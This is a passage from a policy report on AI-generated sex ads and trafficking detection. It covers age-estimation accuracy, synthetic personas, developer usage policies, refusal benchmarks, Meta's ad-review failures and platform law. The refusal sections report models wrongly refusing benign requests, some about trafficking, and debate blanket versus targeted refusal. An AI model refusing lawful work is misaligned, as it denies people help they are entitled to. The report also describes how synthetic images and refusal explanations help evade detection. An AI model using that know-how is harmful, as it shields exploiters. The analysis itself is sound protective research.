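Varied text is the most serious of the three for detection. The trafficker in the example could produce 30 different ads in an hour, so he would no longer have to choose between saving time and avoiding obvious duplicates.

A trafficker who used AI to write ads would still have to manage the accounts. In an operation that INTERPOL describes, police noticed an influx of Brazilian women on adult services websites in Ireland and suspected that one person was behind the numerous accounts. Irish and Brazilian officers then identified a suspected recruiter with links to an organised crime group. In another case, Dutch and Venezuelan police ran the faces of women advertised as Venezuelan escorts through INTERPOL's databases and found a match to a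 notice seeking information about a person. Different wording in the ads would not have prevented police from linking the accounts or matching the face, although a synthetic picture could have prevented the face match.

On this evidence, AI writing probably has a moderate effect on the detection of sex ads and a larger effect on recruitment. The effect on ads will probably be largest on sites that check only the text.

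## Synthetic photographs and the estimation of age

When sites and police look beyond an ad's wording, they usually turn to its photographs. A photograph can help an investigator find a missing person, work out where it was taken, or connect the ad with others. It also gives an impression of age, which matters because a trafficking case involving a child requires no proof of force or deception. Photographs are most useful for these purposes when they show the person being sold, which is harder to assume now that image models can generate them.

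### What investigators take from a photograph

Face-matching software converts each face into a set of numbers, then compares two sets to estimate whether they come from the same person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the software now works very well despite changes in pose, lighting and expression. It can therefore match an ad photograph to a very different picture of the same woman. Dutch and Venezuelan police relied on this when they ran escorts' faces through INTERPOL's databases.

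A match is only a lead, because a large search produces false matches even when the software is very accurate. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, and police use it to compare 1,000 missing people with 60,000 ad photographs, it will make 60 million comparisons and about 60 false matches.

A synthetic face cannot lead police to the woman behind the ad, because it isn't hers. Any match would be false and might send officers to someone unconnected to the case. Altered pictures of real people cause a similar problem. Ornelas (2026), in *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*, interviewed a British sex worker who searched for leaked copies of her pictures and found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity. If a stranger used such a picture in an ad, a correct face match would lead police to her instead of the person being sold.

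Investigators also look at the background to identify the hotel. Hotel-recognition software compares details such as the headboard and carpet with stored pictures of known hotels, and an app called TraffickCam collects such pictures from travellers. Hotel chains furnish many rooms alike, and the person in the foreground hides part of the room, so the software is most useful for producing a short list. Even a correct match shows only where someone took the picture, perhaps months earlier. If an image model made the background, there is no real room to find, but software that always returns its closest matches will still suggest hotels.

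The details in a photograph that help police find a room can also help an abuser. Ornelas describes a Polish sex worker whose former partner sent altered nude pictures of them to their family. The pictures spread online. The originals showed parts of the house and neighbourhood, so people worked out the address, and the worker had to move. An independent advertiser therefore has a good reason to replace the background as well as hide their face.

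A newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find, and its face identifies nobody. But if an operator uses the same invented woman on several accounts, her face still links them. An altered photograph may also keep some real evidence, such as the room behind a false face.

### Photographs in closed cases

Photographs were a poor guide to trafficking even before image models became widely available. *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich and Meyer, 2021) gives police and prosecutors the results of the American comparison with closed cases. The comparison covered features that investigators treat as warning signs, including hidden faces, hotel rooms, professional photography and tattoos that might be a trafficker's brand. Most of the photo indicators tested had no significant association with trafficking.

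The result for hidden faces surprised the survivors in the study's focus group. But independent workers also hide their faces, and Lugo-Graulich and Meyer note that poses and photographic styles are fairly uniform across ads. Recognising a hotel room in a picture may help police find someone, but the room is also weak evidence about whether anyone is controlling her.

A young-looking face did not indicate trafficking in the closed cases. The guide also explains that such a face is hard to interpret because traffickers may use cosmetics to make a child look older, adults use filters to look younger, and the picture may show someone else.

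Lugo-Graulich and Meyer conclude that photographs are unreliable for identifying victims unless police are already looking for a specific person. Synthetic images make even that search less reliable, because it works only if the ad shows her real face.

### How accurately software estimates age

Age estimation is a different task from face matching. The software estimates a person's age in years from a single face, and it is trained on photographs of people whose ages were known. It doesn't require the person's identity.

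NIST tests age-estimation software on roughly 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In 2014, NIST reported that the best program estimated age to within five years for 67 per cent of people, with an average error of 4.3 years. A decade later, Hanaoka and colleagues reported that the lowest average error on the same collection of visa photographs was 3.1 years.

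Average error is a poor measure of how well software keeps children off a site. It counts underestimates and overestimates alike, but a child passes as an adult only when the software's estimate is too high. Sites and shops therefore often use a safety margin. Under the Challenge 25 policy, anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older gets through, and everyone else must provide other proof of age. NIST uses "false positive" to mean a child who gets through, which is the reverse of the term's meaning in ad screening, so the table below uses "wrongly passed" instead.

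The table gives results for 14- to 17-year-olds from three of the 33 programs in NIST's August 2025 update. Immigration offices take photographs in a standard setting, while border posts use webcams, whose images have lower contrast and more varied head positions.

| Program and type of photograph | Average error, boys | Boys wrongly passed as 25 or over | Average error, girls | Girls wrongly passed as 25 or over |
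|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002, office | 1.7 years | 0.2% | 1.9 years | 0.9% |
| Idemia 002, border | 1.7 years | 0.5% | 2.1 years | 1.3% |
| Yoti 003, office | 1.6 years | 0.8% | 3.1 years | 5.6% |
| Yoti 003, border | 3.0 years | 7.7% | 5.0 years | 19.7% |
| Jumio 000, office | 3.0 years | 2.1% | 4.8 years | 8.8% |
| Jumio 000, border | 7.0 years | 22.9% | 9.4 years | 42.9% |

All three programs wrongly passed more girls than boys, and more children in webcam pictures than in office pictures. This was the usual pattern, though a few programs did better on the border photographs. Both differences are a problem for screening sex ads, because many of the ads advertise women and girls and use pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions.

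The error is also more common among older children. In office photographs, averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth, Yoti 003 classed 1 per cent of 14-year-olds, 3.9 per cent of 16-year-olds and 6.7 per cent of 17-year-olds as 25 or over. A test with many younger children would therefore make the software look safer than a test with mostly 17-year-olds.

Region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough substitute for ethnicity, can matter even more. Innovatrics 001 wrongly passed 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and about 1 per cent of those born in East Asia. Dermalog 001 passed 31 per cent of girls born in Eastern Europe and 13 per cent of those born in East Africa. Because the pattern of errors differs between programs, no general adjustment would correct them, and a site would have to test the program it planned to use on people like its own advertisers.

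Newer software seems to be better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, an industry news article on NIST's results of 15 May 2026, reports that average errors and differences between demographic groups are falling. It gives the lowest rate of minors wrongly passed under Challenge 25 as 1.7 per cent, for a new Dermalog program. The article does not specify the ages or photographs behind that figure, so the figure can't be compared directly with the August 2025 results.

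NIST's tests also omit some of the conditions most relevant to ads. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effects of cosmetics, disguises or deliberate attempts to fool the software. Picture size may matter too, since advertisers often post small or cropped photographs. NIST now reports average error by the number of pixels between a person's pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, but those figures come from police mugshots, which are far more uniform than ad photographs.

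Age-estimation software can give quite different estimates for the same face. When NIST staff ran the software on a one-minute video of a colleague, the estimates varied from frame to frame while he sat almost still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. An estimate from one ad photograph therefore has a wide margin of error, even if the picture is genuine. If the face is synthetic, the software will still give an estimate, but it will be unrelated to the age of the person being sold.

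### Why an estimate cannot clear an ad

A simple model shows how often a child could pass without any safety margin. Suppose the software's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with no general tendency to guess high or low. Its average error is three years, ignoring direction. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is then:

3 × √(π ÷ 2) ≈ 3.76 years

The software will estimate that a girl who has just turned 16 is 18 or over if it overestimates her age by at least two years. Two years is about 0.53 standard deviations (2 ÷ 3.76). About 30 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the software would classify about three in ten of these girls as adults.

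Age-estimation software that mistook about 30 per cent of 16-year-olds for adults, and about 30 per cent of 20-year-olds for children, would mostly flag adults on a site where few of the people pictured were children. If the site had 1,000 genuine photographs, 20 of them of 16-year-olds and 980 of 20-year-olds, the software would flag about 14 of the children as under 18 and miss the other six. It would also flag about 291 of the adults, so fewer than 5 per cent of the people it flagged would be children.

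In this model, raising the pass mark to 25 would let through fewer than 1 per cent of the 16-year-olds, but it would also stop about 91 per cent of the 20-year-olds. In tests on NIST's office photographs, programs passed between 0.8 and 44 per cent of the 16-year-olds, and the program that passed the fewest also stopped about 90 per cent of the 20-year-olds. On a site where most advertisers are young adults, age estimation with a safe pass mark would mainly exempt older people from showing a document.

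In practice, large errors are also more common than the bell curve predicts. If errors followed the curve, a program with an average error of three years would pass about 1 per cent of 14- to 17-year-olds as 25 or over. In NIST's results, programs with that average error passed between 1.4 and 7.7 per cent, depending on the software, the children's sex and the type of photograph. A site therefore cannot work out how many children will get through from a supplier's claim about average error.

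The safe pass mark varies just as widely between programs. To let through no more than 10 per cent of 16-year-olds in office photographs, a site would need a pass mark between 21 and 30. To let through no more than 1 per cent of 17-year-olds, it would need one between 26 and 36.

A low age estimate can still be a good reason to ask for proof of age, but a high one should never be a reason to close an inquiry when there is other evidence that the person is a child, such as a report from a relative.

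### Synthetic personas for sale

Someone who wants pictures of an invented woman can hire a freelancer to make them. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman), a paper for a security workshop in February 2026, reports 593 listings for sexual AI images and related services on Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace that bans adult content and sexual deepfakes. The services included creating invented "influencers" with a consistent appearance.

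Many of the listings named sites where the buyer could use the pictures. The subscription site OnlyFans appeared in 54.2 per cent, Instagram in 29.5 per cent and Fanvue, another subscription site, in 24.1 per cent. The most common pair was OnlyFans and Instagram, which the researchers interpret as a plan to attract people on Instagram and charge them on OnlyFans. The listings are good evidence that people sell synthetic personas openly, and they make it less surprising that European investigators reported fake profiles on subscription sites in May 2026.

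The study isn't about trafficking ads and reports no figure for sites that advertise in-person commercial sex. It looks at what sellers offered, not at who bought the pictures or how they used them. A buyer might want to convince subscribers that an invented woman is real, which sexually exploits nobody unless the pictures are based on a real person. Dawoud and colleagues also point out that adult performers may want synthetic pictures of themselves. A trafficker could buy the same service, but the study has no evidence that any did.

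The size and growth of the market are also uncertain. A language model classified the listings, and a researcher who checked a sample by hand found that every "sexual" label was correct but that the model had missed other sexual listings. The count of 593 is therefore probably too low. Fewer than half of those 593 listings had made a sale, and the median estimated revenue among those that had was only $60.

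About 75 per cent of these sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28 per cent in ordinary AI categories. Dawoud and colleagues interpret this as rapid growth, which is probably part of the explanation. Fiverr also prohibits these listings, and the researchers could not see any it had removed. If Fiverr regularly closes such accounts, most of the remaining ones will be new even if the market isn't growing.

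The paper also reports that 82.8 per cent of the listings had features that could produce a deepfake of a real person, but only 22 per cent offered to train a custom model or mentioned using a customer's photographs. The larger figure also includes face-swapping and seems to depend on a broad reading of the sellers' descriptions, so it should not be treated as the share of sellers who would make pictures of someone without her consent.

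### Detectors and origin labels

Sites could look for synthetic pictures directly. Detection software usually searches for patterns that image models leave in a picture's fine detail. Websites often shrink and compress uploads, which discards some of that detail, and each repost or screenshot can discard more. Training a detector on compressed pictures can help, but it may still do badly on pictures from a newer model.

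A detector's accuracy on original files probably overstates its accuracy on ads. Nobody appears to have published a test on commercial sex ads, where many genuine photographs have been through beauty filters or face-hiding edits. These edits also make it unclear what should count as synthetic. A detector may flag both a retouched photograph of a real woman and a picture of an invented one, but only the retouched photograph could help police find someone.

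Origin labels record how a picture was made. One kind attaches signed metadata to the file, which is strong evidence if it is still there, but many sites remove metadata from uploads. Another kind is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which usually survives ordinary compression better, although heavy editing can damage it.

Both kinds depend on the image tool adding a label. On Fiverr, sellers of sexual images mostly named open tools that people can run on their own computers, and rarely the commercial services with strict content rules. The makers of open tools can't ensure that every copy adds a label, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a picture came from a camera.

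A label that survives shows that software made or changed the picture, but not why. Ornelas spoke to a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work and had taken care that no advertising photograph revealed their identity, because the authorities could sanction them if they were exposed. If sites removed every labelled picture, people in that position would have to choose between showing their faces and not advertising. It would be more sensible for sites to ask advertisers to submit a genuine photograph privately.

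### What a live identity check can establish

Neither the ad's pictures nor an age estimate based on them can prove age, so sites that want proof have to check the person. In a live identity check, she shows an identity document and then her face on camera. Software compares her face with the document and checks whether the camera is filming a person rather than a photograph or generated video. If the check works, it establishes that the document's owner was present and how old she is.

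Matching a live face to an identity document gives much better evidence than an age estimate, but the document may be forged, or the software may accept a relative who looks similar. NIST's age tests do not cover live sessions or attacks on them, so a good score is not evidence that a company's live check can resist a generated face.

The site also has to match the check to the person pictured in the ad. If it verifies only the account holder, an adult controller can pass and then upload pictures of someone else. Comparing every new photograph with the verified face would help, but it would fail for advertisers who hide their faces and would require the site to keep sensitive data. Repeating the check periodically could show whether the same woman could still appear on camera, but not whether she still controlled the account.

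A live check can also help find missing people, which the debate about age tends to overlook. It gives the site a real face and a name, even if every picture in the ad is synthetic. With a proper legal request, police could compare that face with a missing-person record.

The same record is dangerous if it leaks. Ornelas reports that platforms usually ask for identifying information before taking down abusive pictures, which can put sex workers at risk of exposure.

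Even a perfect check of age and identity would miss most trafficking victims if most were adults. Suppose a site advertises 50 victims, five of them children and 45 adults. The check would stop the five children and let the 45 adults through, so its recall as a test for trafficking would be 10 per cent.

The adults would pass because the check covers only identity and age, and they could give both truthfully while under someone else's control. A private conversation in a woman's own language, at a time her controller did not choose, would give her a better chance to say she was being coerced, though survivors' accounts suggest she might still be too frightened.

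## Rules and tests of AI models and platforms

Advertising sites check an ad after someone has written it. The company behind a chatbot can act earlier, because the user must request the ad and may explain who it is for. The company can forbid requests for commercial sex ads in its terms, train the model to refuse them and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

### What the developers prohibit

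Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, prohibits customers from engaging in or facilitating "human trafficking or prostitution". It separately prohibits facilitating the trafficking of minors, and defines a minor as anyone under 18 in any country. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) use broader terms.

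| Company | Trafficking | Prostitution | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned by name | Banned by name | Banned |
| OpenAI | Not named, but bans on illicit services and child exploitation apply | Not named | No general ban for adults, but bans on sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content |
| Google | Not named, but bans on illegal activities and child exploitation apply | Not named | Banned, with pornography as an example |

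OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists human trafficking and forced labour among the severe harms that the models should never facilitate.

The companies differ more on independent adult workers. Read literally, Anthropic's current ban on facilitating prostitution seems to cover an ad by a self-employed woman in England, where selling sex is legal. She could argue that it doesn't, because the ban appears under a heading about breaking the law, and an older version of the policy referred to "illegal services such as human trafficking or prostitution". Anthropic also says it does not exclude any line of business as long as each use follows the rules. OpenAI's ban on "illicit" services leaves more room for a lawful ad, and Google's rules might allow one that is not sexually explicit.

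Some general rules would apply to a controller even if nobody could prove trafficking. Anthropic forbids using its models to get around another platform's safeguards or to convince people they are talking to a human. That would cover a man who had Claude, Anthropic's model, answer buyers in a woman's name. OpenAI bans impersonation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

The same policies restrict the use of these models to detect trafficking. Anthropic allows content moderation, so a site could use Claude to review ads. It does not allow Claude to be used for decisions about whom the police should investigate, though it may agree different terms with a government. OpenAI requires its approval for law enforcement uses, and prohibits predicting solely from personal traits or profiling that someone will commit a crime.

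OpenAI uses classifiers, lists of blocked terms, fingerprints of known images and human reviewers to find violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Because many people reach a model through another company's product, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider how someone could misuse their product for trafficking, especially if it handles messages or edits images. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* notes that Claude does not produce photorealistic images, so an advertiser who used it for the text would need another tool for the pictures.

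### How often models refuse

Researchers have to test how a company's models behave, because its usage policy only describes what the company wants. They usually send a model a fixed set of prompts and count the refusals. Several of these tests cover trafficking, but the published scores mostly combine it with other subjects.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied, fully or partly, 21 per cent of the time. For prompts about sex-related crimes, they failed to comply about 92 per cent of the time. That category, taken from a standard list of harms, groups sex trafficking and prostitution with sexual assault and harassment, so the score cannot show whether a model treats a trafficker differently from an independent worker. The core of the test also had only ten prompts per category, so a single prompt that most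 models answered could account for the remaining 8 per cent.

Even developers who want fewer refusals make an exception for trafficking. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes *RefusalBench*, a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models tend to refuse. Models normally gain points for answering, but in three categories, including exploitation and human trafficking, they gain points for refusing. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode and GPT-5 scored 11.3, so Hermes 4 answered far more of the prompts overall. The categories average only about five prompts each, so the total scores are almost no evidence of how either model handles trafficking.

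Anthropic tests its models for both harmful responses and refusals of benign requests. The tests in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 used prompts in seven languages from 16 policy areas. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model gave a harmless response to 96.3 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.09 per cent of benign ones. In the app, the figures were 98.5 and 0.47 per cent. The tests did not include the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies to real customers.

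In Anthropic's child safety test, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to every harmful request sent as a single message. Anthropic also says the model consistently rejected attempts to get help recruiting or abusing child victims of sex trafficking. It did less well in longer conversations, responding appropriately throughout in 86 per cent of them without the app's instructions and 99 per cent with them. This is the most relevant recent result, although Anthropic wrote and graded the test itself, and the test concerned children.

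There is also some evidence of unnecessary refusals. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic report, records that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of benign requests, against 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly in three areas, including human trafficking. A survivor, a student or a charity worker might well have sent such a request. The later figure for Opus 5 is lower, at 0.09 per cent, but the two reports may not have used the same prompts.

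A model that rarely refuses harmless requests on one test may also refuse them often on another. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that a small model, Airavata-7B, wrongly refused 41 per cent of the prompts in one set and under 2 per cent in another, although both sets were built to detect unnecessary refusals. A test reflects a sex worker's experience only if it includes requests like hers. If a company bans help with prostitution, its testers would probably class her ad as harmful, so refusing to write it would improve the model's safety score.

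### Deciding whether to write the ad

International human rights law bans slavery without exception, even in a war or national emergency. A developer can therefore reasonably adopt an equally absolute rule against helping traffickers. This rule is hard to apply because a trafficker and an independent sex worker could send the same request.

A developer could have its model refuse to write any commercial sex ads. This requires no judgement about the user, and it denies help to every trafficker who asks. It also reduces the developer's legal risk in the United States, where FOSTA-SESTA covers the prostitution of consenting adults. But if 1,000 people ask for an ad and 50 of them are traffickers, the other 950 also lose help, and the traffickers can still write their own ads. The loss is greatest for a woman who writes poorly in the local language and may have to go back to an agency or a friend.

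The way a model refuses can add to the harm. Most models in the study by Li and colleagues justified their refusals on ethical grounds, often presenting the request as wrong. The researchers warn that this may make people feel ashamed or provoked in sensitive situations. They did not study users' reactions, so the warning is a hypothesis, but a plausible one for sex workers. A trafficked woman might also ask a chatbot to write an ad because someone has told her to. If the chatbot lectures her, she may be less likely to ask it for help later.

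Alternatively, the model could refuse only when the conversation contains signs of a minor, control or concealment. If the user gives an age under 18, the model should clearly refuse, and the company should report the case. Signs of control might include the user saying that the person advertised has not agreed. Concealment might mean a request to hide the person's age or who is running the ad.

Suppose such signs appear in 15 of the 50 traffickers' requests and in 19 of the other 950. The model would refuse 34 requests, 15 of them (44 per cent) correctly. It would wrongly refuse 19 people instead of 950, but it would write ads for 35 traffickers. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much worse if traffickers learned to leave out the relevant details.

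Some of these signs have innocent explanations, so the model should rely mainly on what the user says about age and consent. It could ask who the ad is for, but a controller can lie, and an honest answer leaves a sensitive record with an AI company. For a worker in a country where selling sex is a crime, that record may be more dangerous than the model's refusal to write the ad.

Explaining a refusal can also help people get around safeguards. Anthropic found that when Opus 5 declined to help with coordinated fake posting, it sometimes gave enough detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect it. If a refusal reveals which detail triggered it, a trafficker can omit that detail next time. Giving no reason avoids this but leaves honest users unsure why they were refused.

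Whether or not it writes the ad, the model could also provide safety information, such as how to screen clients, what to do if someone else is taking the money, and how to contact a support organisation. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred safe general information to a refusal without explanation. Such advice is useful to an independent worker and possibly to a victim. It gives a trafficker little help, but it also does little to stop him. If the model writes the ad as well, the trafficker gets what he wanted, and if it gives only advice, the independent worker still has no ad. A controller who reads a victim's phone might also find the conversation and punish her for it.

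Where adults can lawfully advertise, the best compromise is probably for a chatbot to refuse when there are strong signs of trafficking and offer safety information to everyone else who asks for an ad. The evidence so far suggests that AI writing has only a moderate effect on the detection of sex ads, which is a weak reason to refuse 950 lawful users. The case for refusing them would be stronger if investigators found traffickers using chatbots to produce ads in large numbers, or if sites relied mainly on wording to identify victims.

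### Models that anyone can download

Refusals work only while the company controls the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can change its instructions or training, and the company can't stop them by closing an account.

*UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images. The open-source models showed no sign of a working safety filter and did not refuse unsafe requests, while the commercial models had robust safeguards. The difference was largely due to refusals, since most of GPT-5's harmless results came from declining the request rather than turning it into a safe picture.

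This limits what strict rules at the large companies can achieve. A trafficker with some technical skill can use an open model, while an independent worker who relies on an ordinary chatbot app has to accept its rules. But many offenders may not bother to set up their own model, and the OSCE expected most to use ordinary consumer products, so refusals at the large companies could still deter some of them. Refusals are most worthwhile where a single successful misuse would do very serious harm and few lawful users need the help, as with anything involving children.

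### The audit of Meta's ad review

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that investigates technology companies, tested a later stage, when a platform decides whether to publish a paid ad. In *Broken Promises*, published in September 2026, TTP reported 332 ads with child sexual abuse imagery on Facebook and Instagram. Most used AI to turn a photograph of a child into a sexual video. TTP traced several of the photographs to real children.

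Of the 332 ads, 298 promoted apps that generate images or video, and TTP confirmed that 182 ads led to apps in Apple's store that could undress people in photographs or put them into sex videos. None of the ads were for trafficked children, so the audit tests how well Meta reviews ads for prohibited imagery, not whether it can detect trafficking.

TTP gave its first 53 examples to the magazine *WIRED* in early August. Meta said that many of them predated AI technology it had recently launched to catch such ads at upload. TTP then looked for newer ads and found hundreds that had run since. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Caught Running Hundreds Of Ads Featuring AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images*, puts the number since the beginning of August at more than 250. *WIRED*'s total for a period that began in 2025 was over 350, slightly higher than TTP's.

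Outside reports did not reliably correct the mistakes. TTP reported 129 ads while they were still running. Meta replied that 73 did not break its rules and that it had already removed the other 56. In one case, Meta took down an ad but left an identical one up. Matching software should have caught the copy, because Meta says it has had technology since 2019 that finds near-identical pictures and videos.

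Meta also gave 113 of the removed ads a label that did not mention children, such as adult nudity, and changed those labels only after TTP pointed them out. This could make Meta's published figures on child exploitation too low. It might also affect which cases reach the authorities, although TTP did not establish whether Meta had reported the ads.

Meta did not answer TTP's questions, but its spokesperson replied to *WIRED*. According to Tom's Guide's *AI is turning ordinary photos of kids into sexual abuse imagery*, she said the company tolerates neither "nudify" apps nor child exploitation, whether the pictures are real or AI-generated. She said offenders try to evade detection, and that some videos were hard to catch because the child appeared only briefly or was blurred. Meta had already removed many of the ads, most had fewer than 200 impressions, and they brought in less than $5,000.

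The claim about small audiences is consistent with TTP's data. The ads reached about 35,800 people in the EU and the UK, or roughly 108 per ad. But 262 of them also ran in the United States, where Meta's public archive doesn't include reach figures. Small audiences don't explain why reviewers cleared 73 ads after someone had reported them. David Pham, a former Meta employee quoted by Maxwell, gave some support to the point about evasion when he said that offenders found a way around each new detection method within one to five days.

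TTP's audit searched for ads that had got through, and nobody outside Meta knows how many similar ads the company blocked. The 332 ads it found prove that the new technology missed many, but they cannot be used to estimate what share it caught.

Meta also appears to have missed simpler clues. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 ads in its sample promoted web addresses or publishers that the outlet had already reported to Meta. Checking an ad's destination against a list doesn't depend on the ad's wording or pictures. TTP also noticed connections between accounts, many of which had the same profile photograph.

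### What the law requires of platforms

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 covers sites where users post content, including foreign sites with enough connection to the country. Their owners must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce it and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. The Act's priority offences include human trafficking and controlling prostitution for gain. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. AI companies also have duties under the Act, and OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) commits the company to complying with them.

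A site can treat an ad as illegal if the information it has gives it reasonable grounds to infer that an offence has taken place. It does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Since an ad's text rarely provides those grounds, account and payment records are likely to matter more. The duty to assess risk also applies to the service as a whole, so a site should consider how easily one person can run many profiles, even if no single ad is clearly illegal.

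The EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to monitor everything users post. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal content and explain their decisions to remove it. If a hosting company learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must tell the authorities. Lawmakers intended this duty to cover trafficking, among other crimes.

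Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, including an annual risk assessment and a public archive of the ads they carry. The 12 sites in the UK Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's study together had fewer than 45 million visits worldwide in a month, so none would reach the threshold. The stricter rules therefore apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to the sites where much of the commercial sex advertising appears.

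The archive rule has already helped TTP, which found most of its examples because Meta keeps ads shown in the EU or the UK in its archive for a year. Most American ads disappear from the archive when they stop running. The Act also requires platforms to show on whose behalf an ad runs and who paid for it. TTP found those fields blank or filled with gibberish in many of the European ads. This appears to breach the Act, and it also removed a way of linking advertisers.

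American law concentrates on reporting. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, an online provider that knows of apparent child sex trafficking on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Before the act, providers had to report child abuse imagery but could choose whether to report trafficking. They must also now preserve the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives investigators more time to obtain an ad and its account records. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report.

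The REPORT Act does not cover adult victims or require providers to search for trafficking. A company that does not search may never gain the knowledge that triggers its duty to report. A company may also not realise that it has something to report if a moderator labels a child as an adult, as happened in 113 cases at Meta.

Much of the pressure on Meta in 2026 came from state and local officials. The company lost the New Mexico case and, according to TTP, agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general and promised new safety features for teenagers. After TTP published its audit, San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu (2026), wrote to Meta about the ads and cited his office's earlier lawsuit against websites that sell sexual deepfakes. These actions concern young users and abusive imagery, and would do little to help an adult whose controller used a chatbot to write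 her ad.
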